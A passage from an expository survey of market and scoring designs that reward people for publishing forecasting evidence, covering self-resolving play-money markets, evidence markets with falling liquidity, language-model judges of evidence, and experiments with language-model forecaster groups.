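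The gain came entirely from those listeners. They switched to the right answer 55.8% of the time if they heard the explanation and 42.8% of the time if they saw only the answer. Listeners who were right and met someone who was wrong gave up their correct answer about 23% of the time in both conditions. Hearing the explanations didn't help them recognize the bad ones, even though only about 5% were sound. In a later version of *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026) say more cautiously that listening "somewhat improves" average accuracy.

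Listeners seemed to respond more to detail than to logic. Explanations of correct answers were more detailed, which accounts for about 60% of the difference between the two groups of listeners, while argument quality accounts for at most 25%. Detail was a good guide because the speakers wanted their listeners to be right. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between detail and correctness might reverse when speakers want to persuade. A contributor to the supervisor scheme with a financial stake in the outcome elsewhere would have that motive, and she could add as much detail as she liked to a false rationale.

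The experiment doesn't test the supervisor's promise, because every speaker had to explain. It also provides little information about overlapping evidence, because the speakers were teaching financial reasoning and had no private facts that listeners might have counted twice.

Srinivasan and colleagues expect later experts to correct misleading rationales, and the payment rule rewards them for moving the forecast back. But a correction may not undo all the damage. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of a made-up company's analyst reviews were positive. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, sometimes with a short story supporting it, and then learned that the information was about a different company. A false verdict alone still shifted their estimates by about 1 percentage point, and a verdict with a story shifted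 them by 4.2 points. People were also more confident after a false story. About a third of the stories' average effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

An error of four points is small compared with the 14-point error that the electrician's false rationale caused, so correcting a false rationale would still remove most of the harm. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with more neutral ones, the extra effect disappeared. A supervisor could therefore ask experts to state what they know without dramatizing it, though a true rationale might also persuade fewer people when stated plainly.

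## Trade first, then publish: a play-money market with a chat

*Tell Me Why* relies on a supervisor who keeps his promise to ignore bare forecasts, and its basic version pays people only once the outcome is known. Researchers arguing over an open hypothesis may have no supervisor and no outcome to wait for. Osipov and Osipov designed a market that needs neither. Traders publish their evidence because this raises the value of contracts they have already bought.

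### Four rules and an invitation

The contracts are on a hypothesis, H, and everyone starts with the same limited amount of play money. The market can close only after nobody has traded for an announced length of time, so nobody can shift the price at the last second. A random draw then decides the payout, with the final price as the probability. If the price ends at 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the contracts pay 1 each and a 30% chance that they pay nothing. Anyone can post in a public chat.

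None of these rules depends on whether H is true. The organizers connect the market to H only by inviting people to trade as though the truth of H decided the payout and, once they have entered the market, to post their private evidence in a form others can check. Nobody has to accept the invitation. Afterwards the organizers can give people real rewards in proportion to their final play-money balances. Osipov and Osipov see this as a new way to fund research.

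*From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (2022), the first version of the proposal, also suggested trading on whether a given problem will be solved. Experts could then earn money by posting obstacles or ways around them.

### One run of the market

In the example of three equally likely explanations, H, A and B, two experts have each privately ruled out one of H's rivals. Uninformed traders open the market and settle on a price of 1/3 for H.

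The first expert knows that A is false, so she gives H a probability of 1/2. She buys at 1/3 and then posts her proof. Everyone else now gives H a probability of 1/2 too, and the price moves there. If it stays there, each of her contracts has an even chance of paying 1, so she expects a profit of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 per contract, or 50% of her stake.

If she buys and says nothing, the others still give H a probability of 1/3 and trade the price back to 1/3. Her contracts then pay with probability 1/3, so her expected profit is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. In an ordinary market, which pays according to the truth, she would expect to make 1/6 per contract whether or not she told anyone.

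The second expert knows that B is false and has read that A is too. He buys at 1/2, posts his proof, and the price goes to 1. The draw is now certain to pay, so he makes 1/2 per contract, doubling his stake. If he stayed silent, the price would return to 1/2 and he would expect no profit. The first expert's contracts, which cost her 1/3, also pay 1, so she makes 2/3 on each, four times what she expected. If later evidence had gone against H, she would have lost money.

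Someone who copies the first expert after reading her post has to pay 1/2, so copying earns nothing on average. The expert can therefore publish without giving her profit away. But everyone stakes the same amount, which caps her reward. An expert whose finding moves the price from 80% to 82% earns only 2.5% of her stake on average, however long the finding took.

In the publish-later markets of Almenberg and colleagues, traders could also profit from a result before others saw it, but the experimenters published it rather than the traders.

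### Two theorems

In their first theorem, Osipov and Osipov prove that if traders all believe that the others are following the invitation, and that the others believe this too, then each trader does best by following it as well. When trading stops, the price equals the probability of H given everything in the chat, and nobody holds private evidence that would change this probability.

Some evidence may still be missing from the chat. With the matching-coins contract, a trader has no more reason to post what she saw than to trade on it, so the chat doesn't help.

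The second theorem shows that this failure can't happen if all the private evidence consists of direct arguments. A direct argument either settles H, rules out some of the ways in which H could be false, or rules out some of the ways in which it could be true. Osipov and Osipov prove that trading then ends either with H publicly proved or disproved, or with every argument posted in the chat. If H is still open and a trader can rule out one of the remaining ways in which it could be false, doing so raises her probability for H, and she values the contract above its price. She can profit by buying it and then posting her argument, so trading hasn't finished.

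The proof that A is false is a direct argument, but seeing heads isn't, because it rules out one way for the coins to match and one way for them to differ. A passed inspection at the ferry terminal isn't a direct argument either, because it makes an on-time opening likelier without ruling anything out on one side only. The electrician still has a reason to post the inspection result under the first theorem, since it changes her probability. Osipov and Osipov expect that private evidence will rarely balance as exactly as the coins do, but they haven't proved this for their market.

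### What the proofs take for granted

Both theorems need enough uninformed traders to push the price back to the public probability after a silent purchase and before the next informed expert arrives. Suppose a silent buyer pushes the price from 1/3 to 0.4. Someone who sells to her at 0.4 expects to make about 0.07 per contract if the others sell too. He would hesitate if he thought she had evidence and would post it later. Osipov and Osipov's traders don't expect this, because they believe she is following the invitation and would already have posted any evidence she had.

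Ignoring a silent purchase is like the supervisor's promise in *Tell Me Why*, but easier to keep. A trader who expects the other traders to push the price back to 1/3 makes money by joining them, even if he suspects that the silent buyer is right, because the payout depends on the price. It is less clear why uninformed traders would take part, since they earn nothing on average unless somebody makes a mistake.

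The formal model also assumes that nobody thinks about other informed experts until they appear. Osipov and Osipov argue informally that this doesn't matter. A trader who expects more evidence, but can't tell which way it will point, should still expect the final price to equal, on average, her current probability of H.

The experts must also be able to prove what they know, and claims without proof must have no effect. A mathematical argument meets this condition better than a laboratory result, where readers have to trust that the data are real. An experienced port pilot with a hunch he can't explain doesn't meet it. Osipov and Osipov expect such knowledge to reach the price through ordinary trading if many people share it, but if only one pilot has it, the others would undo his trades.

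They also assume that the price settles at the right probability once all the evidence is public. In support, they cite the public markets of Almenberg and colleagues, where final prices were good. But in one of those markets, traders were too confident for three rounds in a row. Those traders also knew that their pay would depend on the truth, so the experiment can't show how people would behave when it doesn't.

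Finally, the proofs exclude evidence that an expert could release in parts that push the price in opposite directions. Suppose the electrician knows about the passed inspection and the late gangways. Together they leave the ferry terminal at 50%, so she would have nothing to gain if she had to post them at once. If she can split them, she buys at 0.5, posts the inspection result and waits for the price to reach 0.7. She then sells everything, bets against the terminal, and posts the news about the gangways, which brings the price back to 0.5. She makes 0.2 per contract in each direction, and whoever bought at 0.7 loses.

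Osipov and Osipov accept that this can happen outside the formal model. Both facts end up in the chat, because she always gains by posting the next one. But anyone who acted on the 70% in the meantime would have been misled, as they would by a bluff in an ordinary market.

### Collusion and forged evidence

Their treatment of manipulation is also informal. The first worry is that one trader might move the price alone. The equal stakes and the waiting period before closing make this difficult. The 2022 version went further and based the draw on the median trader's belief, estimated from everyone's orders with a method developed on sports betting data. A single trader can move a median much less than a price. But because each account gets its own stake, equal stakes only work if each person has one account.

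In the worst case, all the traders collude against an automated market maker. With an LMSR and b = 100, they could push the price from 1/3 to 1 and collect 100·ln(3), or about 110. Osipov and Osipov point out that the operator's loss is limited, as it is in an ordinary market. But conspirators in an ordinary market collect only if H is true, while here they collect either way, and the price is worthless as a forecast. Careful readers can protect themselves by comparing the final price with the evidence in the chat afterwards. An organizer who refused to pay out because the two disagreed would be acting as a supervisor.

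Forged evidence is harder to deal with. If a false proof moves the price from 1/3 to 1/2, anyone who can refute it can sell at 1/2, post the refutation and make 1/6 per contract when the price falls back. Osipov and Osipov add that even the forger has this incentive, since she can sell her contracts, bet the other way and expose her own forgery. They conclude that lies will tend to come out. But a forger who has faked an experiment may be the only person able to prove it, and a confession would end her career. If she keeps quiet, the price stays at 1/2 and she keeps her expected profit. Sceptics without proof can't just bet against her and wait for the truth to come out, as they could in an ordinary market, because the truth never affects the payout in this one.

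### Will people take the question at face value?

Everything so far depends on traders believing that the others are trading on H. If they all expect the price to go to 1 for some other reason, they do best to buy, and the price will go to 1. Keynes compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which people try to guess whom the others will pick. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) takes this view of self-resolving markets, which pay out on their own final price or reports. It calls them a bubble without fundamental value and argues that there is no good reason to expect them to work. A 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate was right about 75% of them, and its organizers paid out on the final prices because the replications were late. The paper doesn't count this as a success for self-resolving markets, because the traders had thought they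 were in an ordinary market.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, are more hopeful. They argue that traders who need to guess what others will do have only the question itself in common, so they will answer it as asked. Shares are a partial parallel. People who buy them mostly care about the price at which they can sell, but company profits still affect that price.

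They tested this with six people over ten rounds. In each round, three people traded in a market that paid according to the real share of black balls in a virtual urn, and the other three traded in one that paid according to its own closing price. Everyone got five random draws from the urn, a minute apart. The markets closed at an unannounced time one to two minutes after the last draw, so nobody could safely set the price with a final bet.

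The self-resolving markets were closer to the true share, with an average squared error of 0.012 against 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Almost all of that gap comes from the ninth round, when the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true share was 28%. Since 72% was the share of white balls, somebody may have mixed up the colours. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014 respectively.

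Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that twenty markets are too few for a statistical test. Two of the six participants couldn't clearly explain how the payouts differed. The instructions also told traders in the self-resolving markets that the price represented the market's judgement of the draws, which may have nudged them towards answering the question. Ahlstrom-Vij's follow-up, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that the two kinds of market were practically equivalent in accuracy.

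These results support the first half of Osipov and Osipov's invitation, which is to trade as though the truth decided the payout. They don't test the second half, because the traders had nothing to publish. No one had a motive to distort the price either, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams warn that the slightest sign of manipulation might break the convention.

### Paying on the last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do without the outcome in a different way. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability once. After each report, the market stops with a small fixed probability. The last report then stands in for the truth. If the forecast was q₀ before someone reported q, and the last report is r, she earns

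b·[r·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

This is the LMSR payment averaged over the two outcomes, with r as the probability of "yes". It also removes the luck of a random draw. If the electrician moves the forecast from 50% to 70% and the last report is 70%, she earns 8.2 (with b = 100). If later evidence raises the last report to 84%, she earns about 20.

She can sometimes gain by exaggerating. If the last forecaster comes straight after her, has no evidence and believes whatever she reports, she would earn 64 instead of 8.2 by claiming 99%. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last k forecasters a flat fee and score only the earlier ones, so that at least k people with evidence of their own report after each scored forecaster. With enough independent evidence after hers, an exaggeration has too little effect on the last report to be worth making. They prove that honest reporting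 is then an equilibrium. If everybody instead repeats the same number, nobody after the first person earns anything from the score, because they don't change the forecast.

The k needed to guarantee honesty depends on how much the strength of people's evidence varies. If all the evidence is as strong as the electrician's, the formula from Srinivasan and colleagues gives k = 6. If some people have evidence that is right 90% of the time and others only 55%, it gives about 1,500. A smaller k would often be enough, because the formula covers the worst case. Nobody has tested the design, and they call experiments the most important next step.

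The proof also requires evidence that is independent given the truth. Overlapping evidence breaks this condition, and so does the three-explanation example, because if H is false, exactly one of A and B must be true. Forecasters in this design report only numbers, so the last forecaster can't tell which facts the others share. Traders in Osipov and Osipov's chat can see the overlap if people post.

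### Short sellers who publish their research

Some investors trade first and publish afterwards with real money. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 campaigns in the United States between 2006 and 2011 in which small short sellers published their case against a company. Like an expert with a limited stake of play money, these investors couldn't trade enough to move the price by themselves, and waiting was risky because other people's trades might push it up. By publishing, they got the existing shareholders to sell.

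The companies lost a total of $14.8 billion in market value. Views of their official filings also jumped, which suggests that many readers were checking the evidence themselves. Ljungqvist and Qian conclude that publication made prices reflect the information sooner. A fall in price does not prove that a report was right, though, and a short seller who has already bought the shares back keeps the profit even if the report turns out to be wrong.

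The case of Andrew Left, founder of Citron Research, shows how this can go wrong. In June 2026 a federal jury in Los Angeles found him guilty of securities fraud (The American Bazaar, *Federal jury finds Citron Research founder Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*, 2026). He made $21 million by buying shares soon after publicly advising people to sell them, and selling soon after advising them to buy (Caixin, *做空中概股成名的香橼研究创始人获罪 刑期最高265年*, 2026). Left testified that he had believed everything he wrote (Law Street Media, *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*).

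Even if that was true, his readers couldn't see how quickly he meant to close his position. Other short sellers have begun to tell their readers. Muddy Waters used to disclose that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its position once a report was out. According to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, it has now added "possibly all".

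Osipov and Osipov's rules would let an expert do the same. Once her proof has moved the price from 1/3 to 1/2, she can sell for a certain profit of 1/6 per contract instead of waiting for the draw. Selling early harms nobody if the proof is complete and correct, but if she has left something out, she no longer loses anything when another trader finds it.

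## Evidence markets: paying for evidence and forecasts together

In Osipov and Osipov's market, an expert profits from publishing only if she has already bought contracts. Under *Tell Me Why*, only people who explain their forecasts earn anything. In June 2026 Hossain, Andrade, Zang and Chen proposed evidence markets, which have neither restriction. The port clerk can earn money by reporting the gangway delay without placing a bet, and the port pilot can bet on his hunch without explaining it.

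### Falling liquidity

An evidence market is an LMSR with a liquidity parameter, β, that falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader's payoff is

β(new)·ln(new forecast) − β(old)·ln(old forecast)

where each forecast is the probability of the outcome that then occurs. If she submits no evidence, β stays the same and she gets the ordinary LMSR payoff.

Suppose β is 100, the ferry contract stands at 0.5, and the electrician's report of the passed inspection is good enough to lower β to 90. If she posts the report and leaves the price alone, she earns 90·ln(0.5) − 100·ln(0.5) = 6.9, whether or not the terminal opens on time. If she also moves the price to 0.7, she gains 37.2 if the terminal opens on time and loses 39.0 if it doesn't. She believes there is a 70% chance that it will, so she expects to earn 14.3.

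Moving the price without posting anything would have earned her 8.2 on average. Posting adds 3.6 if the terminal opens and 12.0 if it doesn't, or 6.1 on average. In general,

expected payoff = β(old)·D + [β(old) − β(new)]·H

D is the Kullback-Leibler distance between her forecast and the old one, which the gene experiment used to measure mispricing. H is the entropy of her forecast, which is higher when she is less certain. For a yes-or-no question it is 0.69 at 50%, 0.61 at 70% and 0 at certainty. Hossain and colleagues prove that if the real outcome will settle the market, a trader does best by reporting her true probability and posting all her evidence.

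Her total is the same whether she posts or trades first. If she posts first, she earns 6.9 for the report and expects another 7.4 from trading, because β is already down to 90. If she posts but doesn't trade, the next person to read her report can move the price to 0.7 and take the expected 7.4 instead.

### Strong evidence earns a small bonus

The table shows what a trader expects to earn if she moves the price from 50% to her own probability and her evidence lowers β from 100 to 90.

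| Her probability | For the forecast alone | Extra for posting the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6.9 |
| 70% | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| 90% | 36.8 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 63.7 | 0.6 |

Stronger evidence should also lower β further, which would raise the last two bonuses. But a trader whose evidence makes her certain expects no bonus, however far β falls. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but argue that complete certainty is unrealistic, since a trader would have to buy an unlimited number of shares to push the price to 1.

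A trader who is nearly certain still has little to gain from posting, so even a small effort can put her off. If writing an explanation takes effort worth 5, the bonus of 3.3 at 90% wouldn't cover it, so she would trade without explaining and keep the 36.8. Evidence markets let people bet on hunches, but this weakens the incentive for confident experts to explain themselves.

### What the operator can afford

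With an opening price of 0.5 and β starting at 100, the operator can lose at most 69.3, as in an ordinary LMSR, but is more likely to lose close to that much. If the electrician were the only trader, the operator would pay out 37.2 if the terminal opened and collect 39.0 if it didn't, compared with paying 33.6 or collecting 51.1 in an ordinary LMSR. If evidence drove β down to 0, the operator would lose the full 69.3 whatever the final forecast was.

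The limit also caps what contributors can earn. If a hundred people supplied equally useful evidence while the price stayed at 50%, they would share at most 69.3, or 0.69 each. Paying them $50 each would take a budget of $5,000, which requires a starting β above 7,200.

A lower β also makes the price easier to move. Gensyn, a machine learning company that employs several of the people who proposed the design, presents this as a benefit in *Markets That Explain Themselves*, because traders need less money to bring the price into line with the evidence. But distorting the price also becomes cheaper. Someone who pushes the price from 50% to 90% loses 161 if the event doesn't happen and β is 100, but only 16 if β is 10. Whoever corrects the price also earns a tenth as much.

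Hossain and colleagues also describe a version in which traders buy shares, as on the large exchanges. In this version, evidence can move the price the wrong way. Suppose the electrician has bought 85 "yes" shares, which puts the price at 70 cents. The clerk then posts his bad news about the gangways without trading, and β falls to 90. The price depends on the number of shares sold relative to β, so it rises to 72 cents, even though news of a delay should lower it. Hossain and colleagues note that posting evidence changes the price in this version even if nobody trades. The error gives other traders a reason to sell, but until they do, the price would mislead onlookers.

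### Measuring the quality of evidence

Evidence markets need a way to measure the quality of each piece of evidence. For questions that a real outcome will settle, Hossain and colleagues adapt the use of a language model as supervisor. The model outputs a probability before and after reading each submission, and the quality of the evidence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. If the electrician's report raises the model's probability from 50% to 70%, its quality is 0.082. If the clerk's report then lowers the probability back to 50%, its quality is 0.087. Somebody who repeats the electrician's report earns nothing, because the model's probability already reflects it.

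As in the supervisor scheme, the first trader to report one of two matching coins earns nothing, because her report doesn't change the model's probability.

The model is also supposed to use its knowledge of the world to discount false claims. That should work for claims about public facts, but the model can't look up an inspection result that only the electrician knows. If it accepts a true report from her, it will probably also accept a plausible false one. Hossain and colleagues point out that the damage is limited when an outside event settles the market, because a forged report can waste the operator's money and clutter the record but can't change which side wins.

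### Letting the evidence settle the question

Some questions can't be settled by waiting for an event. Gensyn's example is a market on whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing indemnification clauses in contracts. A litigator who never gambles posts a clause that GPT-5 misreads and Claude gets right, and earns money without taking a position. Other people add clauses or trade on the result. Once the market has collected enough evidence, it pays out based on that evidence.

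Suppose the market closes after 100 clauses. Each model's score is the share of clauses it handled correctly, from 0 to 1. The operator then holds a lottery in which a model's chance of winning is

exp(its score / τ) / (sum of exp(score / τ) over all the models)

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the lottery favours the higher score. Unlike a self-resolving market that pays out on its own last price, this one can't pay the traders simply for agreeing with each other.

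The lottery is meant to discourage traders from withholding evidence. A trader who has bet on Claude might keep back the clauses that Claude misreads, so that other people's clauses take their place. Hossain and colleagues prove that the total change this causes in the models' chances of winning, summed over all the models, is at most the trader's share of the evidence divided by τ. If she holds 5 of the 100 clauses and the operator wants to limit the total change to 0.05, τ must be at least 1. She can then raise Claude's chance by at most 2.5 percentage points and lower GPT-5's by the same amount.

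But this makes the payout much less responsive to the evidence. Even if all 100 clauses favour Claude, its chance of winning is only e / (e + 1), or 73%. The table gives Claude's chance of winning at three temperatures, assuming that exactly one model gets each clause right.

| Temperature | 60 clauses favour Claude | 80 favour Claude | All 100 favour Claude | Most that a holder of 5 clauses can shift Claude's chance |
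|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 73% | 2.5 points |
| 0.25 | 69% | 92% | 98% | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 25 points |

Limiting the shift in probabilities doesn't make honesty strictly the best policy. Hossain and colleagues prove only that there is a limit to what a trader can gain by withholding evidence, and at a temperature of 1 that limit is high. With two models and β starting at 100, the limit for a holder of 5 clauses is 35, although the electrician expected only 14.3 in total for her forecast and evidence. Guaranteeing a gain below 1 would require a temperature of about 21, at which a model favoured by every clause would win only 51% of the time. The formula covers the worst case, so the gain from withholding may usually be much smaller.

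The operator also has to guess the largest share of the clauses that any one trader will hold. That share could be far more than 5%, because anyone can write a contract clause, perhaps with a language model's help. If one trader could supply 60 of the 100 clauses, keeping the total shift to 0.05 would require a temperature of 12, and a side favored by all the evidence would win 52% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues reply that the lottery only decides who gets paid, and that anyone who wants to know which model is better can look at the scores or the clauses themselves. This is a good answer for a law firm choosing software, but it means the price can't be read as the probability that Claude is better. At a temperature of 1, rational traders would keep the price between 27 and 73 cents, and a price of 65 cents means they expect about 80 of the 100 clauses to favour Claude.

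Even the scores can mislead, because the traders who choose the clauses have bet on the result. Suppose the two models are equally good and each misreads a different tenth of all clauses. If ten people who have bet on Claude and one who has bet on GPT-5 search equally hard for clauses that help their side, about 91% of the submissions will favour Claude. Nobody has forged or withheld anything, but the scores mostly reflect the number of people on each side. The theorem doesn't cover this, since it compares posting all the evidence a trader already holds with posting only part of it.

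For comparisons like this, Hossain and colleagues suggest scoring each clause by the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right. With four models, a clause that only one gets right scores 3, and one that two get right scores 1. A clause scores 0 if every model gets it right or every model gets it wrong. This rewards people for finding tests that separate the models, whereas a flat bounty would pay the same for every clause. But the score affects only the payment, and every clause counts equally in the lottery.

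### A language model as judge

When evidence decides the payout, a forged clause can distort the payout as well as waste money. Hossain and colleagues rule out asking other traders to check submissions. A trader with a bet would approve only evidence that helped her side, and one who planned to trade later would have a reason to reject all evidence, because each accepted item lowers β and so reduces the pay for moving the price.

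Instead, a language model accepts or rejects each submission and gives its reasons. Anyone who disagrees has a limited time to stake money on a challenge. If several people want to challenge the ruling, an auction gives the right to the highest bidder, who writes a counter-argument. The same model reads the whole exchange and rules again. If it reverses its ruling, the challenger gets her stake back and a small reward from trading fees. Otherwise she loses the stake.

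A small reward may not attract many challenges. A challenger who stakes 10 for a reward of 1 must be more than about 91% sure of winning to expect a profit. She wins only if the model reverses its ruling, whether or not she is right. A trader whose bet depends on the ruling has much more to gain, so the people most willing to dispute rulings may also have the strongest reasons to mislead.

Asking a model to reconsider can also make its answers worse. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three language models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) settled 1,189 Kalshi questions using the same search results. The best model working alone got 82.4% right, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence got 83.4%. When the models could read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models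 dropped correct answers after reading confident wrong ones. The dispute procedure also has a model reconsider its answer after reading an argument against it, so it could fail in the same way. Today's strongest models would probably make fewer mistakes, though, and deciding whether an event happened is different from checking a piece of evidence.

Kota also found that when all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, their rulings were right 97.9% of the time. An evidence market could accept such rulings automatically and send the rest to people. Human review would cost more, and in a market that collects hundreds of items, checking the evidence could easily cost more than buying it.

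In July 2026, Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposed giving the second ruling to voters who stake tokens and requiring a large majority to overturn the model. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold under Gensyn's formula is 95%. An attacker would then need 95% of the votes to overturn a correct ruling, but only about 5% to protect a wrong one. The paper's proof requires that the model's first ruling doesn't depend on who has bet what. A market can roughly achieve this by fixing the model and its instructions in advance and letting it read only outside sources. In an evidence market, the model reads material from people who may have bets, so fixing its instructions isn't enough.

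The large exchanges haven't solved the problem of judging either. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to UMA, where token holders vote. In 2025 a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit first resolved to "yes", and then the token holders changed it to "no". According to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Gensyn cites, nine wallets control nearly half of the voting power, and in more than 300 disputes over a year, at least one voter held a position in the disputed market. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes keeping votes backed by stakes and adding a second level of review for some cases. It proves that manipulation is unprofitable in the markets its rules allow, and its simulations on Polymarket and UMA data suggest that modest rewards would attract enough voters.

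Checking also takes time, and traders won't wait for it. Hossain and colleagues would execute every order immediately, charge the most the trader could owe once the checks are finished, and refund any excess later. Suppose someone buys 85 "yes" shares at a starting price of 50 cents while the model is checking a report that could lower β from 100 to 90. The shares cost about $51.30 if the model rejects the report and $52.20 if it accepts it, so the buyer pays $52.20 and gets about 90 cents back if the report is rejected.

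### Finding evidence and coming back

Hossain and colleagues assume traders already have their evidence, and say that the cost of finding it remains an open problem. Their payments help cover that cost. The electrician would spend up to 14.3 to learn the inspection result, compared with 8.2 in an ordinary LMSR. But if earlier evidence had already halved β, and her report lowered it by only 5, she would expect to earn only 7.2. Research that costs 10 would then be worth doing at the start of the market but not later.

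Their analysis also considers a trader who submits once. A trader who can come back may do better by releasing her evidence in parts, as in Osipov and Osipov's market. If the electrician posts her news about the inspection and the gangways together, the language model stays at 50% and she earns nothing. If she posts only the inspection result, β falls to 90 and she earns 6.9. Other traders then move the price to 70%. She posts the news about the gangways and moves the price back to 50%, which she expects to earn her another 7.8. If the second report lowers β by another 10, she also earns another 6.9, for a total of about 21.7.

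The operator has then paid for two reports that cancel out. It could make this less profitable by recalculating the quality of each trader's evidence as a whole when the market closes, but a trader could get around that by using two accounts.

### Gensyn's own market

Nobody has yet tested an evidence market with traders. Gensyn, which runs a market called Delphi, has a commercial interest in the idea. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, the company has raised over $78 million, and people who create markets on Delphi earn a 1.5% fee.

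The first version of Delphi, from December 2025, came close to the paper's main example. Users traded on which AI model would win a series of evaluations, but they earned money only by backing the winner (Gensyn, *Introducing Delphi*). Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) describes the pricing as an ordinary LMSR with a fixed limit on the operator's loss.

Gensyn launched a new version of Delphi in April 2026 that lets users create their own markets and has AI settle them. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says the platform uses dynamic pari-mutuel pricing, in which the losers' stakes pay the winners. This means no operator has to absorb losses, but evidence markets depend on such an operator to pay for the evidence. In September Gensyn hired Rafael Frongillo and Bo Waggoner, two prediction-market researchers whom Hossain and colleagues thank for their comments. Its news in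 late November still listed no evidence market.

Gensyn recommends an ordinary prediction market for questions that will resolve soon, cheaply and without controversy. It advises against evidence markets if nobody can break the question into pieces that a judge can check at a reasonable cost. For the remaining questions, it says it still needs reliable judging, a measure of quality for each use and a new trading interface. Kalshi and Polymarket could not simply add the payments to their existing markets, because they match buyers with sellers through order books and have no β to lower.

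## Language-model forecasters that share evidence

Evidence markets remain untested, and the experiments on human teams couldn't separate the effect of exchanging evidence from the effects of encouragement and effort. Language models allow cleaner tests. An experimenter can give each copy of a model different documents, so she knows which copy has which facts. She can also run the same questions without discussion. Because no prize goes to the best copy, a copy told to share has no competitive reason to withhold evidence.

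### Three models compare forecasts

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one of them.

For each question, Schneider and Schramm had Gemini condense the comments on Metaculus into three separate packets. In groups with shared information, every model got all three packets, while in groups with distributed information, each model got a different one. The models first forecast alone and explained their reasoning. Each then read the other two models' forecasts and explanations and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

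The table shows the average log loss, which is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Before reading the others | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, shared information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, distributed information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Same model, shared information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Same model, distributed information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

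Only different models with shared information improved by a statistically significant margin. The p-value of 0.017 isn't corrected for the four comparisons, and a standard correction would require one below 0.0125. The gain is also small, equivalent to a forecaster who always put 60.6% on the right answer (a log loss of 0.501) putting 61.8% on it instead (0.481). Different models with distributed information gained about as much, but their results varied more, and the experiment could reliably detect only a gain of 0.047 or more.

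Copies of one model did slightly worse after reading each other's output, though this could be chance. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies have the same blind spots because they have the same training, so a copy's explanation offers no outside view.

If the models were pooling evidence, the groups with distributed information should have gained more, because the other groups had no facts left to share. But the packets were of little use. Before any exchange, models given one packet or all three were not significantly more accurate than models given none. For example, one question was whether new claims for US unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a certain week. The first packet gave the latest figure, 247,000, and the other two covered layoffs and the states where claims had risen, which add little to that figure. The experiment therefore suggests that different models can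 improve each other's reasoning a little, but it can't show whether they pool evidence.

The groups with distributed information started out slightly ahead (0.475 against 0.501), although each of their members had read less. This may be due to chance, or to models making more varied mistakes when they read different things.

### Dealing out the documents

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, built a forecasting system, InfoDelphi, around the idea that agents should read different evidence. They collected up to 20 documents for each of 250 settled Polymarket questions and 231 questions from another set, FutureX, and screened them to remove anything that gave away the outcome. Most of their tests used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from 2026.

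InfoDelphi ranks the documents by how well their words match the question. It gives the top half to all three agents and hands out the rest one at a time in rotation. With 20 documents, each agent reads the ten shared ones and three or four that no other agent has.

In the first round, each agent gives a probability and a rationale that cites documents. In the second, it reads the other agents' rationales and the full text of every document they cited, but not their probabilities. It then forecasts again, and the system averages the three forecasts.

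The last step pulls the average towards 30%, because these models overestimated how likely events were. Above 30%, it halves the distance, so 70% becomes 50%. Below 30%, it removes a fifth of the distance, so 25% becomes 26%. The Good Judgment Project's formula usually moved averages the other way, towards 0 or 100%, because those averages were too cautious.

One Polymarket question, opened after the Alaska summit of August 2025, asked whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by 30 November. Two agents read coverage of the summit and put the chance at 97%. The third had private documents that described the summit as over, with no further meeting scheduled, and put it at 3%. After reading the third agent's rationale, the other two lowered their estimates to 7% and 8%. No meeting took place by the deadline.

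In another case, private evidence seems to have played no part. Three agents forecast whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" on a television show. Two gave probabilities of 68% and 72%, citing an interview in which she had used the word. The third gave 22%, since a particular word is unlikely to come up in one broadcast. The other two were persuaded by this argument, and she didn't say the word. Both had cited the interview in the first round, so it must have been one of the shared documents, which the third agent had also read.

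### How much the split documents explain

Li, Tao and colleagues compared InfoDelphi with nine other methods, all using the same model and documents. The table shows InfoDelphi's Brier score minus that of each of three rivals, so negative numbers favour InfoDelphi. Brier scores run from 0 to 1, and the brackets give 95% intervals. "Rival corrected" means the rival's forecasts also went through the final step that pulls them towards 30%.

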